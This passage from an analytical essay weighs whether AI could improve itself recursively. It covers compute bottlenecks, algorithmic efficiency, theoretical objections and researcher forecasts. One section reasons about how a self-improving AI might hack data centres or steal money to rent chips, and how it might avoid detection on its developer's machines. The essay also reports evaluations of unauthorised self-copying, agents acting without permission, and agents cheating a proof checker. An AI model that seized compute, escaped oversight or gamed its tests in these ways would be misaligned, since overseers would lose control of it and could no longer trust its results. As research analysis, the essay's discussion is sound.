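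In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provided evidence for the messiness by comparing extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

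This bears on Tadepalli's capability estimate, which uses METR's horizon. The estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows rather than how long it is, so the size of the gap matters little, but slower growth would lower the estimate. With his other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall below 1 if the horizon doubled about every 15 months instead of every 131 days. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish such a trend, but if it continued, capability could replace efficiency as the main obstacle.

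### Do METR's findings change the inputs?

METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, after all these models and Naam's September essay. It found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which counts against Naam's statement that there were no signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz also stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

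However, a doubling doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic kept adding staff and chips, and a loop with a ratio below 1 amplifies the progress they produce. If the ratio is p, each gain brings a further gain p times as large, and total progress is eventually 1 ÷ (1 − p) times what it would have been without the loop. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace, and a ratio of 0.67 triples it. Cotra's estimate that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before is consistent with a loop that would fade if Anthropic stopped growing. It is also consistent with a stronger loop, because improvements take time to speed up later work, so the full effect may not be visible yet.

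The new productivity figures don't settle the matter either. A larger speed-up is not in itself evidence of a stronger loop, because the condition depends on the speed-up per point of capability. Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as productive in spring and about twelve times as fast in October, but the models improved too. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 29 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold speed-up over 29 points is 9% per point, the same as the earlier estimate. If the staff had even better models in October, the speed-up per point was lower. The comparison is very rough, partly because Anthropic's index may not use the same scale as Epoch's.

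METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might have narrowed the range for the return to research, but Anthropic withheld them. Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli and Naam therefore still have to rely on older, less direct figures.

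## Is a self-improving program free of physical constraints?

A program runs on chips, which cost money, use electricity and take time to finish a calculation. Most models of self-sustaining acceleration assume a fixed supply of chips. If better software can't keep speeding up research with that fixed supply, then software doesn't escape physical limits.

### What an improvement uses up

AI research needs chips to test ideas in experiments, to run automated researchers, and to train the successor model. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate possible bottlenecks. With a fixed number of chips, a company that runs more automated researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

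Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power was equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to training the models it released. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The other 90% at OpenAI went mostly to experiments, though it also covers generating training data and training models that were never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, for instance after a failed job, so this 90% of spending probably accounted for less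 than 90% of the operations performed.

Someone who believes in runaway self-improvement could see that 90% as waste that a cleverer researcher would avoid, while a sceptic could see it as necessary for finding out what works, even for the best human researchers. Companies behind the frontier can avoid some of it by copying others, which a program that has overtaken everyone could not do.

Training also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

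### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reduced this dispute to one number, the elasticity of substitution, written here as s. It measures how easily research labour can stand in for research compute. In their model,

research effort = [g × C^r + (1 − g) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) ÷ s.

C is compute for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and g is the weight of compute. When s is 1, the formula becomes C^g × L^(1 − g).

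The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows enormously while the chips for experiments stay the same, with g set to one half.

| s | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times the effort | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If s is below 1, compute imposes a ceiling, however many brilliant AI researchers there are. A runaway would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If s is above 1, compute doesn't impose a ceiling, and whether a runaway happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

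To estimate s, they looked at what companies did as chips got cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips will then buy far more compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee had risen steeply, and they estimated s at 2.58, well above the threshold.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's best model. A unit of compute got much cheaper over the decade, but models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still put a growing share of their money into compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with people. The estimate of s in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically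 indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate for that year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't matter, because only changes in the ratio affect s. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the second version has to estimate how companies trade experiments against people from data in which the number of experiments doesn't vary.

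The first version is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, s fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. Better data may come from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but repeating the calculation properly would require several years of such snapshots from several companies.

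The most important question is how well small experiments predict large ones. If a researcher can reliably extrapolate from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed factor of a thousand doesn't help because it raises the ceiling only once, but an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep raising it. Claude Opus 5.5's efficient use of compute in TasteVal is some evidence that models can get more out of each experiment, but those tasks fitted on one chip. Davidson points out that the value of many improvements is only visible in large runs, which suggests that extrapolation has limits.

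The history of AI research gives the optimists some support. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. However, among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. OpenAI could easily keep up with that, since its stock of chips has roughly quadrupled each year. If the stock stopped growing, five years of doubling would make an experiment take up 32 times as large a share of it.

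Anthropic's recent acceleration may also owe more to chips than METR's assessment implied. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. When he counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. He uses Greenblatt's formula with an exponent of 0.45 for research compute, under which doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%.

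If the aim is to explain Anthropic's progress, it's reasonable to credit AI with the extra chips too, since it made them worth buying. But a program confined to its existing chips would get only the 46%. By the same formula, doubling the pace on those chips would take about 3.5 times the labour, which is also Kwa's guess.

Some forecasts assume an answer to this dispute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how AI agents' abilities would change if companies' compute grew more slowly. They assume that investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, so a slowdown would hold back AI abilities both directly and through slower algorithmic progress. They note that this assumption rules out runaway self-improvement through software alone, so their forecast can't be used as evidence against it.

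### How fast can the loop turn?

Even with plenty of chips, an improvement can't help to produce the next one until it is part of a working system. Burtsev calls the time this takes the feedback delay. If his reproduction number R is above 1, a small gain grows with each cycle, but however much research the company does, the yearly growth rate can't exceed

ln(R) ÷ delay.

With an R of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is 0.405 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.81 a year. This means 2.25-fold growth a year, the same as multiplying by 1.5 for each of the two cycles. Hiring more researchers can bring the company closer to this limit but can't raise it.

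The limit applies to a small lead over the path AI would have followed anyway, not to total ability. It also allows faster progress than it seems to, because Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper AI makes a fixed set of research tasks. Suppose a discovery halves the cost of those tasks compared with what it would otherwise have been. If that lead grows 2.25-fold each year on his scale, the tasks become about five times cheaper than they would have been after one year and 33 times cheaper after two, if the approximation still holds by then. This is very fast, but far slower than Alexander's breakthrough every second.

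The limit depends on the delay, and half a year is an assumption that Burtsev considers plausible, not a measurement. With a delay of one month, the limit would be 1.5^12, or about 130-fold growth a year. A new scaffold can be in use within hours, but a new base model on the scale of GPT-4.5 takes three to five months to train, plus time for testing. A company with enough chips can shorten the training, up to a point, by using more of them at once.

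So the yearly limit is loose for improvements to the code around the model and fairly tight for improvements that require a new model. Improvements to the surrounding code seem to level off when the model stays the same, so the slower cycle of new models probably matters more in the long run.

### Making the same chips go further

Proponents reply, with good reason, that better software can substitute for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a company that never bought another chip could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 216 times as many chips at the start. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown a little over threefold a year (Epoch AI). By these figures, software has been contributing more than construction,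 which fits Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress.

Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But these rates describe catching up, and followers can read the leaders' papers or train on the output of their models. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how fast a leader could move ahead on fixed hardware.

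The sixfold figure also comes from a period when researchers' supply of chips was growing several-fold a year, and nobody has seen what happens to the gains when that growth stops. Some of the gains depend on model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the previous design increases as models get larger. A program limited to its existing chips would keep the efficiency gains it already had, but might find new ones more slowly.

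For now, the supply of computing power for AI is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (Epoch AI). Broadcom, which manufactures Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching the equivalent of two million H100s (Epoch AI). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget (Epoch AI).

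The leading AI companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply, which they can't do forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, so they use about 80% of the stock within five years. After that, quadrupling would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies can keep improving software on the chips they have.

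Burtsev also models what happens when software improves faster than the physical supply of compute grows. In one of his scenarios, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 100 times the compute, and the physical supply grows by about 28% a year. If software were the only limit, the transition would take about 12 years. If the supply starts at eight times what human-level AI needs, it reaches the required level in about 10 years and causes no delay. If it starts at only twice the need, it takes about 16 years, so the transition is delayed by about four years while power stations and data centres are built. These inputs are invented, and 28% is far below recent growth. At OpenAI's recent pace of fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

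### Could a hacker steal the chips it lacks?

A program that is excellent at hacking might get around a shortage of chips by taking over other people's. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a GPT-3-era essay on the blog Nintil, points out that a system that can break into data centres could use far more compute than it took to train it.

Running a model takes much less computation than training one, but it requires a lot of memory. GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, while the chips that trained it held at most 32 gigabytes each. Nintil calculates that the 1,024 chips of the training cluster could hold only about 90 copies, although an estimate based on operations alone gave 125,000. The figure of 90 understates how many tasks the cluster could handle at once, because one loaded copy can handle many conversations. But the memory requirement limits the usefulness of an ordinary stolen computer. A typical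 gaming graphics card has 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a small model like those that ran in the Toronto and Cambridge researchers' virus, but far too little for a copy of GPT-3.

Training is much harder to do on stolen machines. A run of 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, would take roughly 40,000 to 90,000 H100s for three months, under Denain and Wu's assumptions about how much of a chip's speed a company can use. A hacker using home computers that each supplied ten trillion useful operations a second, day and night, would need about 1.3 million of them to finish in the same time.

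The connections between the machines would be a worse problem. In the standard training method, the chips repeatedly combine their adjustments to the weights. For a model the size of GPT-3, sending one full set of adjustments takes about 39 hours over a home connection of 20 megabits a second, compared with seven seconds over a fast data-centre link. Training involves many thousands of these exchanges. Methods that exchange adjustments less often reduce the problem, but a large model still wouldn't fit on the machines.

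The chips worth stealing are therefore in data centres. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A training run would need 40,000 to 90,000 chips, less than half a per cent of the 20 million or so sold by then, so the obstacle is keeping the theft secret rather than finding enough chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the lost rent would come to between $160 million and $370 million, and a paying customer would presumably notice that their chips were missing.

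A thief could also steal money and rent the chips. The roughly $3.5 billion that Binance hadn't recovered would pay for at least nine such training runs. If experiments cost nine times as much as the final run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the money would cover both research and training for one or two new models. The thief would still have to find a company willing to rent tens of thousands of chips for months to a customer it knew nothing about. This becomes easier as the requirements fall. The forum user backslashN worries that unmonitored data centres may already be able to train frontier models with under 10^26 operations.

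Evaluations suggest that models have been better at starting unauthorised copies of themselves than at keeping them running. In 2025, AISI's tests found that models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves but struggled to set up copies that would last. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the related risk of agents running inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small deployments of this kind but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them.

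The assessment was weakened by the fact that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The agents in that attack organised themselves for days without permission, but they ran on OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI could shut them down.

For a model trying to improve itself, its developer's computers are in some ways a better target than anyone else's. They already have the weights, the training code and enough fast, closely connected chips, so the model wouldn't have to move anything across the internet. But the developer's staff are also the most likely to notice a large training run that isn't theirs.

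## Does any argument of principle rule it out?

A shortage of chips can slow a self-improving program without making self-improvement impossible. Some critics have looked for a fundamental obstacle in the nature of intelligence, in logic, or in the way people train neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a useful test for such arguments in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). An argument proves too much if it also rules out something humans have already done. For example, people have made AI better every year even though they barely understand their own brains.

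### Can a mind improve without its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his view, intelligence comes from a brain, a body, an upbringing and a culture working together, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language, and people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Building an AI takes a whole civilisation, with its books and computers, and Chollet saw no reason why one AI could then build a better one by itself.

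He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin flips is equally likely and the first two flips are heads, no method can predict the third better than guessing.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, and he illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails,

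probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

The rule starts by giving heads a probability of 50%, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. It can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%. A person is more general still, because they can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. None of the three beats chance on average over all conceivable sequences, but that doesn't matter in a world where most sequences never occur. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that humans are the most general problem-solvers possible.

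The argument from culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. But Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won. Language models provide a better answer, because their training text contains a large part of human culture. The main environment they need for hacking and programming is a computer, which they have.

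Chollet's last major point was that self-reinforcing processes are common and don't explode. He thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though science produces tools for better science. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, and asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster. He guessed that progress might become 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula for how researchers' speed affects progress gives about 45 times. Nobody has tested the formula near that range, but both estimates suggest that progress would be much faster even if outside limits cancelled most of the gain in thinking speed.

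### Cegłowski's hidden premises

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the assumptions behind superintelligence in a 2016 talk. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from 2017, lists 22 of his arguments, some of them jokes with a serious point. One is that Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat but would have had trouble getting one into a carrier, so a superintelligence without a body might be just as unable to make people do what it wants. MIRI answered that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire people, including for physical tasks.

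He also argues that a brain surgeon can't operate on the part of their own brain that is good at surgery, then use the improved skill to operate again. MIRI replied that software differs from brains in this respect, because an AI that finds a more efficient way to do its calculations can install the change, restart and run faster. This is a good reply, but the example is only a gain in speed. Making a network more knowledgeable or better at reasoning usually takes further training, which is slower and less predictable than installing a patch.

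Cegłowski also observed that AI systems were simple mathematical objects that seemed to improve mainly by getting more data, which doesn't suggest they could improve themselves. MIRI conceded that this might be true and argued only that people should prepare early. A better answer now is that algorithms have, by Kaplan's account, contributed more to recent progress than data or chips, and an AI that does research can work on algorithms.

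His most important complaint was that vague words can make an argument seem valid when it uses the same word in two senses. A machine that is "more intelligent" in the sense of being better at AI research might well build a better AI, but it doesn't follow that the machine is better at everything else. MIRI wasn't aware of any case in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on superintelligence, had made this mistake. But another prominent defence of the intelligence explosion does seem to contain it.

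### Would the growth last?

That defence comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he noted that Alan Turing differed fairly little from an average person, yet his work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing was far better at designing such machines than many cleverer people of his day, so the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. It also comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

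David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the strong claim that AI's intelligence will grow faster and faster until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that a period of acceleration isn't enough. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and the forecast Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion.

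Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, Thorstad expects AI to be slowed by physical limits and by bottlenecks, where one step that can't be sped up holds back the rest. These are good reasons to expect growth to end eventually, but we can't infer from them whether it will end below or far above human ability.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For example, exponentially more computing has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

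This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the Elo system used for chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale is the right one for intelligence in general. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much a better model adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

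Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is only partly successful. Bostrom's formula is

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of each unit of improvement.

Runaway growth follows if each doubling of a system's intelligence doubles the effort put into improving it and halves the difficulty of improving it further. To support the second assumption, Bostrom imagined that systems had been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort wasn't constant, since keeping up the growth in transistor counts took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But with transistor counts doubling every two years, chips were gaining transistors about three million times as fast by 2014, so the effort per added transistor still fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence.

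In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply by distinguishing weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of growth.

Suppose AI progress accelerated for three years and then levelled off with systems far better than any human researcher. Thorstad would be right that the growth wasn't sustained, but AI would still be superhuman at improving AI. He argues only that supporters of the strong version haven't met the burden of proof, not that it is physically impossible. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is relevant evidence, but it covers one company for about a year and, like the example of Turing, can't establish that the growth would last.

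### What computing theory rules out

One kind of self-improver is provably impossible, a perfect one that could examine any proposed new version of itself and always decide correctly whether it was better. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no general procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has that property.

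The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a procedure that could decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, and we wanted to know whether some program P ever stops.

1. We write a new program, Q, which first runs P and ignores the result. Q then sorts its list by a method known to work.
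2. If P stops, Q goes on to sort every list correctly. If P runs forever, Q never starts sorting.
3. The judge's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this, so the perfect judge can't exist.

The same proof works if we replace "sorts lists correctly" with "is better at this task than the current version", as long as some better program exists. It also shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has an exploitable flaw. But an attacker doesn't need such a procedure, because one flaw is enough, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel.

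Self-improvement doesn't require a method that decides every case either. Rice's theorem covers all possible programs, with no limit on running time. We can find out whether a new version solves at least 60 of 100 given problems, with an hour for each, by running it for at most 100 hours and counting. A system could also accept only changes it can prove are improvements, as the Gödel machine does, though it would miss other improvements. Human engineers also can't decide every case, yet they improve programs all the time, so an argument from Rice's theorem against all self-improvement fails Yudkowsky's test.

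*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, makes a similar point about chess. Even a very advanced computer couldn't search every possible game and play provably perfect chess, but very strong play takes far less computation. To rule out an ability in practice, we would need a proof that no good approximation exists, and theorists know much less about the limits of approximation than about the limits of exact solutions.

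A system that relies on tests will make mistakes, but it can still improve despite many of them. If 60% of the changes it accepts make it 1% better and 40% make it 1% worse, it will be about 22% better after 100 changes. If the tests become misleading and only 40% of the accepted changes are real improvements, it will get worse while its scores keep rising. So the practical question is whether the tests stay good enough as the system improves.

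### Does success stop where checking stops?

The most serious general objection starts from this problem. Salvaggio argues that getting better at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, doesn't necessarily give models the other abilities that AI research needs, such as choosing a good question or noticing that an approach has failed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested those abilities directly. It took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to answer each one. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

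The agent did all the engineering without help, but its two papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. It started with ideas much like the authors' own, then rejected them after testing them on small datasets it had made or chosen itself. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its budget for model use. A second agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

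Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since. Even so, the failures were clear, and they are the ones that Salvaggio's argument predicts.

The agent had to send its drafts to AI reviewers, and they give the other side some hope because they found many of the flaws that the human authors later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. If models can already recognise weak research, developers might be able to use their verdicts as a reward in training, but a model could learn to please the reviewer. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes an agent that chose its own topics and wrote five papers that AI reviewers considered favourable or borderline for a workshop (2026), though low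 in novelty. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions.

Human verdicts aren't a very reliable reward either. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

A better reply is that a model can learn skills nobody can check directly if it is rewarded for results that can be checked. No program can grade a mathematician's decision to try one approach before another, but a model that finds a proof is rewarded for the whole series of decisions that led to it. AI research also has some checkable results, such as whether a new model predicts text better. Judgement about research should therefore be learnable in the same way, but more slowly, because a model can attempt millions of mathematics problems in training, while a company can afford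 very few full-sized training runs.

Genewein and colleagues think a lack of good tests is one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Even in mathematics, tests can be flawed. They describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they couldn't stop the cheating.

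The report also discusses a deeper version of the objection, which co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier. Models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. For example, a model trained only on writing from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AI has since proved open conjectures such as Aaronson–Ambainis, so it can do much more than repeat known arguments, but people had supplied the concepts needed to state that conjecture. If the barrier is real, it would limit the discovery of a radically new kind of AI more than the steady improvement of the present kind. It would hardly limit hacking, because existing concepts are enough to find new flaws and a computer can check the result.

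### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio's question about the "self" in self-improvement leads to another objection, that a model may need something outside itself to supply variety. He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, which amplifies a sound until it becomes noise. A loop that amplifies good ideas needs variety, but today's agents tend to converge on the same ideas because most are copies of the same trained model.

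Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answered a similar criticism of a paper he wrote with Davidson by imagining a talented researcher called Ava. He argued that if a company could copy her, the copies would start with identical ideas but could retrain and develop new ones. If the company hired more people instead, it would have to choose from a limited pool, and the later recruits would be less able on average. His critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

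Both are right to some extent, and developers can add variety by giving copies different instructions, data or training, or by combining models from several companies. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker agents in its archive partly to preserve variety. Maintaining variety takes extra work, which could slow the loop without making it impossible.

Genewein and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, whether through better code, better data or a better division of labour among agents. By this definition, a company that uses its models to build their successors already has a weak form of recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio's question is still useful for judging how autonomous the process is. If people have to decide at every step whether the new system is better, the loop can't run much faster than they can decide.

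### Normal technology or superintelligence?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the test of research agents, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent, superintelligent beings. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan says that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, and people and organisations have to adapt to those products.

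Adoption can be slow. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan's observation that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. His July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, is more cautious. It defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, with recursive self-improvement as the example. Because of that condition, the framework can't be used as evidence that self-improvement won't happen.

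Genewein and colleagues think AI could have enormous effects even without further breakthroughs. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, particularly if many systems work together, but they don't claim to know how fast AI would improve itself.

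The two views are more compatible than they seem. Hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the loop only by reducing the money available for chips. It offers even less protection against hacking, because an attacker can use AI against a company that has never adopted it.

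## How soon could it happen, and how have past forecasts fared?

Forecasters often give a single date for three events that could be years apart: AI that hacks better than the best specialists, AI that does all of AI research, and AI progress that keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

Superhuman hacking has partly arrived. The best models already beat specialists on cost and breadth, and sometimes on speed, but nobody has shown that they can evade defenders who adapt or find flaws that the best people would miss. The forecasts below are mostly about AI research, and none gives a date for either of these abilities.

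In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

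Nobody has yet demonstrated self-sustaining acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but a feedback loop that would fade without new staff and chips could also have caused the doubling.

### What researchers used to expect

In the early 2010s Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years. Abram Demski, then a PhD student in computer science, answered "very near zero" to all three. He thought processing power would be the limit, and that self-modification couldn't supply more of it. But if the system could copy itself or otherwise get more processing power, he put the odds at 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years.

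Demski's doubt was therefore about a program confined to its own hardware. That doubt looks weaker now because better algorithms can substitute for extra chips, though nobody knows how long algorithmic gains would continue on a fixed set of chips.

Demski also gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2017, a 50% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2062. So someone can expect human-level AI fairly soon and still think a sudden explosion very unlikely. He warned that his dates had moved by a factor of about two while he was thinking about them.

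Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed much larger groups of AI researchers about the explosion argument. They described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, a little over half of respondents said the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

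The same researchers didn't expect AI to go quickly from human level to far beyond it. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' opinions about the argument barely changed, but their forecasts moved earlier. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same odds for 2047. An estimate that moves thirteen years between surveys a year apart is not very informative about when this will happen.

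### Who was wrong, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd included his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most.

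| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
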